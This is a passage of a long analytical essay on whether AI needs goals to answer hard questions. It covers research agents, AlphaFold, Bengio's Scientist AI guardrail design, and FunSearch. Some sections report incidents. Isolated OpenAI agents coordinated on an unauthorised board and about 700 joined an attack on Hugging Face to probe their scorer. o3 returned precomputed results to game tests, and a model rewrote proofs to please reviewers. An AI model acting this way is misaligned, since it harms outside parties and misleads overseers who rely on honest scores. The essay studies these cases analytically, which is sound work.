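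The chess results are a reason for caution, because the network found the winning move and then played something safer. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the same model could plan for "an" but not for a couplet, and they think models learn to plan piecemeal, wherever it reduces their training error enough. Both findings fit a collection of learned habits better than a single goal organising everything the model does, but neither rules out a more unified goal in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training that exposes a model to the consequences of its own bad planning may encourage planning more strongly, and many reasoning models now get this kind of training.

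None of the experiments demonstrates a preference about outcomes. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards "green" as readily as towards "rabbit", and the Sokoban agent took the longer route without trying to return to the short one. These results don't show that the systems are indifferent to outcomes, because the researchers altered the plan itself and may have left nothing in the network that favoured the original. A system with a deeper preference could replace an altered plan with a new one that satisfied it, but the experiments did not test for this. Late layers that favour safe moves in chess do have a preference of a sort, though it concerns moves on the board.

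### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers try to measure goal-directedness from behaviour, without looking for a plan. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. Suppose the crop system can interpret soil chemistry and compare fields when each skill is assessed separately. If it then guesses the cause after a single test, it scores low because it had the skills and didn't use them. This separates lack of effort from lack of ability. But the goal comes from the person giving the task, so a system that ranks steps well but has no preference of its own could also score high.

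In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define goal-directedness by whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give points in only a few situations. The restriction to sparse functions matters because any behaviour is optimal under some reward function. A thermometer, for example, is optimal under one that rewards exactly what it does. Xu and Rivera tested their definition only in toy decision problems. Even if it worked on large models, the labourer who finds the canal leak by halving would probably score well whether or not he cared about the crops.

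Neither measure can distinguish a plan for answering the question from a preference that would persist if the question changed. Christiano's test of changing the question could do better if researchers applied it to a model's activations. They would first find the activations that steer the model's choice of tests in the crop case, then ask the model about the bridge collapse and check whether any of those activations still push it towards the same outcome, such as keeping the project running. They would still have to guess which outcomes to look for.

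## What research systems in use have done

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. The companies' accounts, and outside studies of similar systems, give some idea of who chose the questions, who chose the steps, and what the systems did when they could do something other than answer. The companies did not design this work to test whether inquiry needs a goal.

### Who directs the work

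OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

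By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher running three agents can't approve every step, so the agents must be choosing many steps themselves. This is the economic pressure that Gwern described. But over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from correcting a file name to changing the whole approach, so the figure doesn't show how much of the plan came from people. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

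OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Between January and August the agents produced more in every phase, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. This only weakly supports the claim that people do the planning, because a plan may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary.

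Anthropic published its own measure the same month, using a scale Epoch AI developed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the levels run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. In the crop case, it would analyse the samples the agronomist told it to take. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Told only to "find out why the crop failed", it would plan the tests, and the agronomist would check them. At AL5, AI would also identify the problem, decide what work it required, and deploy the solution. It would notice the falling harvests and start the investigation itself.

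Using ratings made by Claude, Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5. According to Globaia, a group that produces data visualisations, Anthropic checked Claude's ratings against ratings by its staff. Claude and the staff agreed exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly 35 percent of the time. Claude was therefore no worse a judge than a colleague, but the levels are evidently vague. An error of one level matters a great deal here, since one level separates working under close direction from leading.

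People still choose the research questions. Globaia summarises a map by Epoch AI of 62 tasks in AI research, with ratings that Epoch AI calls best guesses. AI typically leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs. It only helps people think when they choose what to work on, decide what to release and allocate computing power. This pattern could result from company policy, so it doesn't show that the systems would be unable to choose their own questions.

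The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August and made more than a billion decisions that month. People could not have made each of those decisions themselves. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000, and a second system picked out about 50 cases a week for people to examine.

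### What outsiders could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace, that human researchers remained in control, and that much of the acceleration came from researchers using models as research assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

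Few outsiders can check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

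Staff impressions are weak evidence of how much a model speeds up research. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive, while METR estimated that the overall pace of progress had about doubled. Both could be right, because a project may have to wait for computing power however fast its programmers work. But in a review that May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of model use at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Experts can also interpret the same data differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already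 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

With those reservations, these accounts describe systems that rank steps, and perhaps hold plans for hours or days, to answer questions that people give them. The accounts describe no task that required a system to care which question it was working on.

### Two unanswered research questions

A company that tests its own systems may choose tasks they handle well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two finished but unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same problems, and they marked the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of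 data is receiving data unlike its training data.

In one test, researchers gave AI agents their research questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented processors for its experiments, and access to the open web. The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

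The agents mostly went wrong in deciding what to pursue. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test found nothing. By repeating this, the agents worked their way down to their weakest ideas. They treated tests that would probably miss a real effect as if they would probably detect it. Suppose the agronomist in the crop case thinks there is an even chance that disease killed the crop, but examines so few roots that she would find lesions only 30 percent of the time if disease was the cause. Finding none should lower her estimate only to 41 percent. If she had examined enough roots to find lesions 90 percent of the time, finding none would lower it to 9 percent.

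The agents also didn't follow their plans. The agent working on personas planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. They could consult AI reviewers, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

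These agents showed the persistence that Soares describes when machines crashed, but they did not keep returning to the question. They lacked a better ranking of tests and a plan they could revise, which are the second and third senses of "goal". It is harder to see how a preference about outcomes would have helped. The researchers disagree about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into an approach.

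Another possible cause is that the agents had no reliable way to tell whether they were making progress. GPT-6 Astra had one when it solved open problems in Lean. Reproducing existing research also gives a system something definite to match, which an original research question does not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later.

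Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so the scaffold alone is unlikely to have caused them. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

### An answer from a predictor

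AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, answered a long-standing scientific question without directing any investigation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for about fifty years biologists had tried to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 did this well enough for most single proteins that many biologists considered the problem largely solved. The organisers of a blind contest tested it on proteins whose shapes experimenters had worked out but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and a score of around 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

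The network receives a protein's sequence along with similar sequences from other species. If two positions tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, which limits the possible shapes. The network passes its draft back through itself a set number of times, then outputs a position for each atom and a confidence score for each part of the shape. It runs no experiments and carries no plan from one protein to the next. It is very close to the predictor in Muehlhauser's taxonomy, except that it gives one answer instead of probabilities for all the possible answers.

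People had already done the inquiry that AlphaFold learned from. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. Working out one structure in a laboratory could take months or years. People also chose which proteins to study. From 2000, for example, a large American programme deliberately picked proteins from families with no known structure, much as an active-learning algorithm selects examples from regions where it has no data. DeepMind also trained the network on its own confident predictions for sequences of unknown structure, but this added no new measurements.

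So the only goal AlphaFold's network needed was a success criterion, which its developers applied during training. The people who gathered the data did the ranking and planning over decades. Few questions have such a large and uniform archive of data or such a clear measure of a good answer. The agronomist's question has neither, and AlphaFold itself does noticeably worse on proteins with few known relatives. It predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein folds into it, which biologists also wanted to know.

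### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, during a test of their ability to attack computer systems, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An investigation METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

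Finding out how a scorer works is an inquiry, though not the one OpenAI assigned. The agents evidently chose their steps to advance it. Since hundreds of them cooperated through the board, they probably also held something like a plan, and the board may have contained as much of it as any single model did.

It is harder to say whether the agents also had a preference about outcomes. They may have wanted a high score and treated the assigned task as a means to it, in which case they would have favoured any outcome that scored well, whether or not they had done the work. Or they may have been trying to do the task and wanted to know what would count as success. If so, they were like an agronomist who is unsure whether her client wants the cause of a crop failure or a remedy for it. She would ask him, but the agents had been set to attack computers, and they attacked one to find out.

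Telling the agents in advance exactly how the scorer worked would help distinguish these readings. If they only wanted to know what counted as success, they would have no further reason to break in. If they wanted the score itself, they might use the information to get it without doing the task.

In June 2025, METR reported on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which it had tested on programming and research-engineering tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program for a certain calculation. Instead, it found the correct result, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that. METR found similar behaviour in about 30 percent of o3's attempts at one set of tasks, but in less than 1 percent of its attempts at a larger set. It suggested that the difference arose because o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such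 behaviour matched what the user had intended, o3 answered no every time.

For that model, knowing how the scorer worked was apparently part of the problem, which favours the first reading. The model need not have represented the score as something it wanted. If some shortcuts had earned rewards during training, it would have learned to take shortcuts, much as Gwern's network learns to keep computing when its training doesn't penalise the time it takes. Google's co-mathematician similarly rewrote flawed proofs to satisfy its reviewers.

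In each of these cases the system pursued something other than the assigned question, such as the scorer's workings, the score or the reviewers' approval. It did not pursue the question too hard. Copying down the result of a calculation doesn't help someone who wants to know how to do it quickly, so in the philosophers' terms, o3 was no more inquiring into its question than the guilty Morse was. This supports blaming the training and the way people set the tasks rather than inquiry itself. People trained these systems against automatic scores, put the scorer or a route to it within reach, and in the Hugging Face case asked for attacks.

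But people who believe that wanting an answer leads to other goals can reply that someone judges the answer to every assigned question. A capable system will work out that the judge matters. If the agronomist's system learns from her ratings, and she tends to accept "salt" without asking for a second test, it may learn to report salt. Better isolation would not remove that incentive, though scoring answers against facts she checks later would reduce it.

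### How much the incidents can show

A handful of cases can't show how often such things happen. People know about the Hugging Face attack because the victim and then OpenAI disclosed it. The Business Times reported that in September OpenAI said it would begin publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, and released the first six. Anthropic's figure of one blocked action in 47,000 is a rate, and it implies more than 21,000 blocks in a month. But a block means only that a monitor flagged the action, and some of those actions were probably harmless. The 700 agents are not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they were reading one another's messages.

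The agents' motives are also uncertain, because METR inferred them from what the agents wrote and did. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one but had used a different method. The messages agents send to coordinate are probably better evidence than later explanations, because other agents act on them, but they still can't show whether an agent would have targeted the scorer in a different test.

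In the study of unpublished research questions, agents worked for days on hard questions with access to the open web, but no program scored their work. Kirgis and colleagues read the model calls and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more compelling. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results. Some collaborators thought settling so early for a negative result was itself a little like gaming the test.

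Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. This is some evidence against the idea that hard questions alone drive systems to acquire resources, as in LessWrong's oracle example. But the agents were not very good at the work, and a system that doesn't see how more resources would help has no reason to seek them.

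## Designs meant to answer hard questions without a goal-directed model

The most direct reply to the argument that hard questions require goals would be a working system that answers them without having any. AlphaFold comes close, but it handles only one kind of question. Other designs aim at a wider range of questions by having a learned model supply knowledge while ordinary code or a person directs the inquiry. The most detailed is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have been developing since 2025.

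### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that would explain the world from observations without acting in it. It could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and later help people build more capable AI safely. The paper warns that either stage of current training could give a model goals that nobody specified and that its answers don't reveal. Developers first train the model to imitate human writing, from which it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people approve of, which may teach it to manage people's opinions.

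The group set out the design formally a year later in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a predictor, which takes a question *y* and some context *x* and returns a probability Q(*y* | *x*). The training target is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ),

the probability that someone would reach by starting from broad prior beliefs P₀ and taking full account of a fixed set Dₙ of *n* records. The training objective J measures how far the predictor is from this target, and it equals zero only when the two agree on every question. The group calls a predictor honest if it reports these probabilities whatever its answers lead to. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the records may be sparse or the prior beliefs poor.

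An explainer proposes statements that may be relevant to the question. A scaffold chooses which questions to send to the predictor and how to use its answers. The predictor also serves as a guardrail by estimating how much harm an answer or action would cause, and the scaffold withholds the answer or action if the estimate is too high.

### Recording claims as claims

A model that learns to continue human text learns what people would write next, whether or not it is true. Bengio's group would instead convert every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. If a farmer tells the agronomist that the seed was bad, the record shows only that he said so.

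Bad seed is then a possible explanation for the farmer's remark. Suppose the predictor starts at 40 percent for bad seed, and farmers blame the seed 80 percent of the time when it is bad and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. The remark raises the probability to 64 percent. A neighbour who only repeats the first farmer's opinion adds no evidence, and the details attached to the record may reveal the repetition. Whenever a question involves a claim, the explainer has to include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations, so that the predictor is trained to judge what is true as well as to predict what people say.

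The explainer also helps with questions that need many steps of reasoning. Suppose the agronomist asks whether an unsampled field will have root lesions. The explainer might propose the statement "batch A carried a fungus". If the predictor gives that statement a 60 percent chance of being true, and lesions a 90 percent chance if it is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false, the overall chance of lesions is 58 percent. The full procedure averages over several such sets of statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the statements could be the steps of a proof sketch. The explainer therefore selects which lines of reasoning to examine, which is a form of step ranking. Developers would train it to do this because nobody could write out the selection by hand.

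Nobody has yet built the software that would sort the sources. The group specifies what it must do but leaves the method open. The sorting is not always obvious, as the crop case shows. A laboratory's report of a fungus looks like a measurement, but if the laboratory mixed up its samples, the dataset would contain a falsehood that the predictor must treat as certain. Recording only that the laboratory reported a fungus would be safer.

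### Training that ignores what answers bring about

In what the group calls consequence-invariant training, the predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but no training signal may depend on those effects. Developers may not adjust the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on which results they prefer. They may not even favour the version that proves more accurate after people have acted on its forecasts. They can, however, add observations of what happened to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it.

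The rule addresses an error-minimising oracle's incentive to make the world easier to predict. One of the group's examples shows that requiring accuracy isn't enough to prevent steering. In it, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of a rise equals the predictor's latest forecast, within limits of 25 and 75 percent. A grain price might behave a little like this if traders followed the forecasts. Every forecast within the limits is accurate, so a predictor could move the number to 10 and keep it near there by forecasting a 75 percent chance of a rise when it is below 10 and a 25 percent chance when it is above.

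The formal condition uses symmetry to exclude such behaviour. The past records don't favour rises over falls, so any future is as likely as the same future with rises and falls swapped, and a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two alike. In the example, its forecasts of a rise at 5 and at −5 must add up to 100 percent. A predictor that steers towards 10 gives 75 percent at both and fails. But a predictor that steers towards zero gives 25 percent at 5 and 75 percent at −5, and passes. Bengio's group acknowledges this gap and adds that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has. These may be hard to find outside toy examples. The group also imposes the condition on the training process, since any real predictor will make some lopsided errors. It concedes that outsiders would struggle to verify the condition from the system's answers.

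Some questions have more than one self-fulfilling answer. If the farmer waters only after a hopeful forecast, a forecast of a 95 percent chance of crop failure and one of 30 percent can both prove accurate. Training does not favour either answer, so the scaffold has to choose by a written rule, such as releasing the forecast that leads to less harm, here 30 percent. The preference for a living crop would then be in code that people can read. The 2025 proposal also suggested having the AI forecast as if it did not exist. That would avoid self-fulfilling answers, but it would make forecasts less accurate wherever people act on them, as they usually intend to when they ask.

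### The safety bound

Even with these rules, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The group's main theorem limits the probability of that. People first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how much the system may raise its log-odds. (The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].) A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than this limit, compared with withholding every answer. The group then sorts all possible predictors into bands by their loss J, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from the honest target. After any number of training steps,

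Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all the bands, which is the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, that chance is at most one in a million.

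Everything then depends on whether C and R are small. The group has no measurements to show this, so it relies on arguments. Its main argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training doesn't favor these predictors, so it shouldn't make them much more common.

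Nearly all of that reassurance comes from assuming that the errors are independent. A single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, for example if a predictor rated every message with an encouraging tone as harmless. If one predictor in a million had that flaw, R would be at least one in a million. The group presents its figure as an illustration and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but it accepts that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Sampling would not help much, because the accurate bands matter most and a random network would almost never be as accurate as a well-trained one. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

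The group also assumes that the honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail, that nobody has rigged the data or the prior beliefs, and that only one predictor is in use. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the records don't reveal. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs research, adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that use the predictor.

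### Who directs the search

In an appendix, Bengio's group addresses the objection that a competitive system would have to be an agent because it would need to run experiments, ask targeted questions and adapt to the answers. They separate the part that acts from the predictor, which has to stay honest. The system may search, run code and query databases, but people or explicit, audited code must direct it. The predictor receives the results only as context for the current question and is not trained on them. If developers train a component to choose the tool calls, they should measure its success by the improvement in J, not by its effects in the world.

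The group writes that an agent with such tools "lies beyond the present paper's scope", and that training the predictor on its own interactions and their effects "leaves the setting analyzed here". The theorem therefore covers the predictor but not the whole system, which the objection was about.

The proposed measure of success, J, also suits some hard questions better than others. It measures the distance between the predictor and the posterior on fixed records. A theorem's proof is already implicit in the axioms, so a search that finds it brings the predictor closer to the posterior. In the crop case, the posterior is split 40, 40 and 20 percent. A predictor that outputs those figures already has no error, so on a literal reading a soil test would not improve its score.

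A chooser that looks for missing evidence needs a different measure. The obvious candidate is expected information gain, calculated from the predictor's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues may have had this in mind in 2025 when they claimed that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without using agents that learn by trial and reward.

However, this measure brings back part of the problem. Suppose the agronomist asks whether field 7 will fail next season, and developers reward a trained chooser for making the answer more certain. Ploughing up the field would make the answer very certain by causing the failure. A question about why last season's crop failed is safer in this respect, because no test can change what happened, though a test can still do damage.

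### The crop failure in this design

Bengio's group has not specified a scaffold for an investigation like the agronomist's, but one could work like this. The farmers' remarks enter as claims and the harvest figures as measurements. The predictor splits its probability between seed, water and disease as before. The explainer generates more specific causes, such as a fungus in the seed or weedkiller from a neighbour's field. The scaffold takes a list of possible tests, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each result would be under each cause, and ranks the tests by expected information gain.

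The guardrail then checks the tests, starting from the top. Suppose the harm that people have named is the loss of the last standing failed field, which has a 1 percent chance of happening anyway. Taking soil samples might raise that chance to 1.1 percent, an increase of 0.10 in log-odds. Ploughing the field to get at the roots might raise it to 60 percent, an increase of 5.0. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail allows the soil test and blocks the ploughing. Someone takes the samples, the scaffold adds the result to the context, and the predictor answers the same questions again.

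The predictor is a stationary oracle in Wang's sense, with no memory between calls, so the scaffold must store the record and any plan. It can work out each test afresh, as the Twenty Questions program did. To leave two fields untouched for later, it needs either a written rule or a calculation that looks several tests ahead.

| Work | Where it happens | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing causes | Explainer | Training |
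| Estimating causes and test results | Predictor | Training |
| Listing possible tests | Scaffold | The agronomist or a trained model |
| Ranking tests | Scaffold | Code, or training if it must look far ahead |
| Keeping the record and any plan | Scaffold | Code |
| Blocking harmful tests | Guardrail | People name the harm, and training supplies the estimates |
| Deciding when to stop | Scaffold | Code |

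The hardest entry to write by hand is the list of tests. Code can rank the tests, but a person or a model has to propose them. The agronomist could think of testing leftover seed, or an ordinary language model could. Bengio's group allows a scaffold to consult an untrusted agentic model, as long as the guardrail checks its proposals. That model may have goals of its own, so safety then depends on how well the guardrail catches their effects.

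Open-ended research would depend even more on training. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well and failed mainly in judging which ideas to pursue, and nobody knows how to write that judgement down as a rule. Developers also have a practical reason to hand such work to a trained component, since delegating goal-directed work to an agentic oracle spares people from coding every intermediate step, as Wang points out.

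### Whether moving the goals is enough

The design keeps all four kinds of goal somewhere in the system. The training objective and the stopping rule are success criteria. The scaffold ranks tests and holds any plan, while the explainer ranks lines of reasoning. The guardrail supplies the strongest kind, a preference about outcomes, because it favours futures without the harm people have named. If the group's argument is sound, the predictor itself has no such preference. LawZero's non-technical overview, which its *Research* page summarises, fits this reading. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system can do, how far it is directed at goals, and how intelligent it is. It proposes limiting the first two while increasing intelligence.

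When the goal is in code, people can read the ranking rule, change the question, and cancel the investigation by stopping the program. If they change the question, nothing in the predictor would keep pushing towards the old one. Soares expects a system that finishes long projects to treat cancellation as an obstacle, but a scaffold that only ranks soil, root and seed tests has no way to resist being stopped, and the predictor gains nothing from finishing.

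The guardrail protects less well against harm that builds up gradually, because it checks one request at a time, and many requests that are acceptable singly might be dangerous together. If each of 100 requests raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, and these increases added up, a harm with a starting probability of 0.1 percent would reach about 13 percent without any request coming near the limit of 0.5. Bengio's group recognises the problem and suggests a budget for the whole investigation, but has not worked out how the separate increases combine. The guardrail also relies on withholding being the cautious choice. If the farmers have to replant in a month, blocking every test hurts them too.

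*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, raises the same issue with an example in which someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. This could happen even if the predictor had no hidden goal. A scaffold could query it for the probability that each of a thousand plans would work and display the highest, and building an agent might well rank first. This is Armstrong's argument that a tool's best advice may be to make it an agent. Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent this, because the scaffold chose the plan. Only the guardrail or the person reading the list could stop it.

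In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter granted that a bit of scaffolding might turn such a system into an agent, but thought it still mattered that people could choose not to add it. It is doubtful that they would, given the economic pressure Gwern describes, and Bengio himself now wants to build agents on this basis. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Bengio believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a more modest role, supervising an agentic scaffold that might, for example, propose installing a software patch. Independent verification and operational controls would surround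 both.

None of this has yet had a practical test that outsiders can examine. LawZero's research page lists formal and conceptual papers on the Scientist AI, and experiments on existing language models, but no trial of a prototype. The group doesn't intend to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people, but it suggests that adapting one with the new objective could still show whether the method makes models safer and more accurate. In such a trial, researchers could also compare the scaffold with an ordinary agent on questions that need many steps. LawZero's claim that safety and accuracy involve no trade-off is about the predictor's estimates, and a cautious scaffold could still investigate more slowly or less well than an agent.

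### Search with a fixed evaluator

A simpler design already works on some open questions. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used FunSearch on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three points lie on a line, where lines wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions, the largest set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, nobody knows the answer, and the largest set known before then had 496 points.

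FunSearch has a language model write short functions that give each point a priority. Fixed code adds points in order of priority, skips any that would complete a line, and scores the function by the number of points in the finished set. FunSearch stores the functions that score well and shows some to the model, which writes a new variation. Over many rounds this produced a set of 512 points. AlphaEvolve, a later system from the same company, applies the method to larger programs. Genewein and colleagues cite its faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and its improvements to chip circuits.

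The goals in this design are in the evaluator, which contains the success criterion, and in the code that ranks the stored functions by score. The model's parameters stay fixed during the search, and it needs no memory of earlier rounds, so no part of the system has to keep a plan. This is good evidence that a long search for an answer to an open question can run without a planning model.

However, the method needs a score that a program can calculate. A program can easily count points, but it can't score "fungus in the seed" unless someone already knows why the crop failed. Even in mathematics, the 512 points show only that a set of that size exists, not that no larger one does, so the original question is still open. The search can also exploit flaws in the scoring. If the counting code had a bug that counted some points twice, the search would tend to keep functions that exploited it,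 although nothing in the system was trying to cheat.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle, which earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden, deals with influence by a different route. Suppose that the farmer's field fails 40 percent of the time when he waters it without seeing any forecast. An oracle that forecasts *q* has an expected squared error on hidden occasions of

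(*q* − 0.4)² + 0.24,

which is smallest when *q* is 40 percent. How the farmer would react to a forecast of 95 percent doesn't enter the formula, so the oracle gains nothing by frightening him. The price is that the forecast describes a farmer who hasn't read it. If he reads 40 percent and waters more, the true chance of failure changes.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle still has a reward to pursue, and it is rewarded only for answers that stay hidden. If one answer in a hundred does, 10,000 questions produce only about a hundred rewards, and for each one someone must establish the truth without the oracle's help. For questions about crop failures, an agronomist would have to complete about a hundred investigations on her own. Bengio's group has a more ambitious aim, a predictor that is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

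Another limit matters more for hard questions. The method can train an oracle to give answers, but not to choose which evidence to collect. A request for leftover seed helps only if somebody reads it and sends the seed to a laboratory. But the oracle is rewarded only on occasions when nobody reads its request, so no test takes place and a good request gets no more reward than a useless one. A person or a separate program would have to choose the tests.
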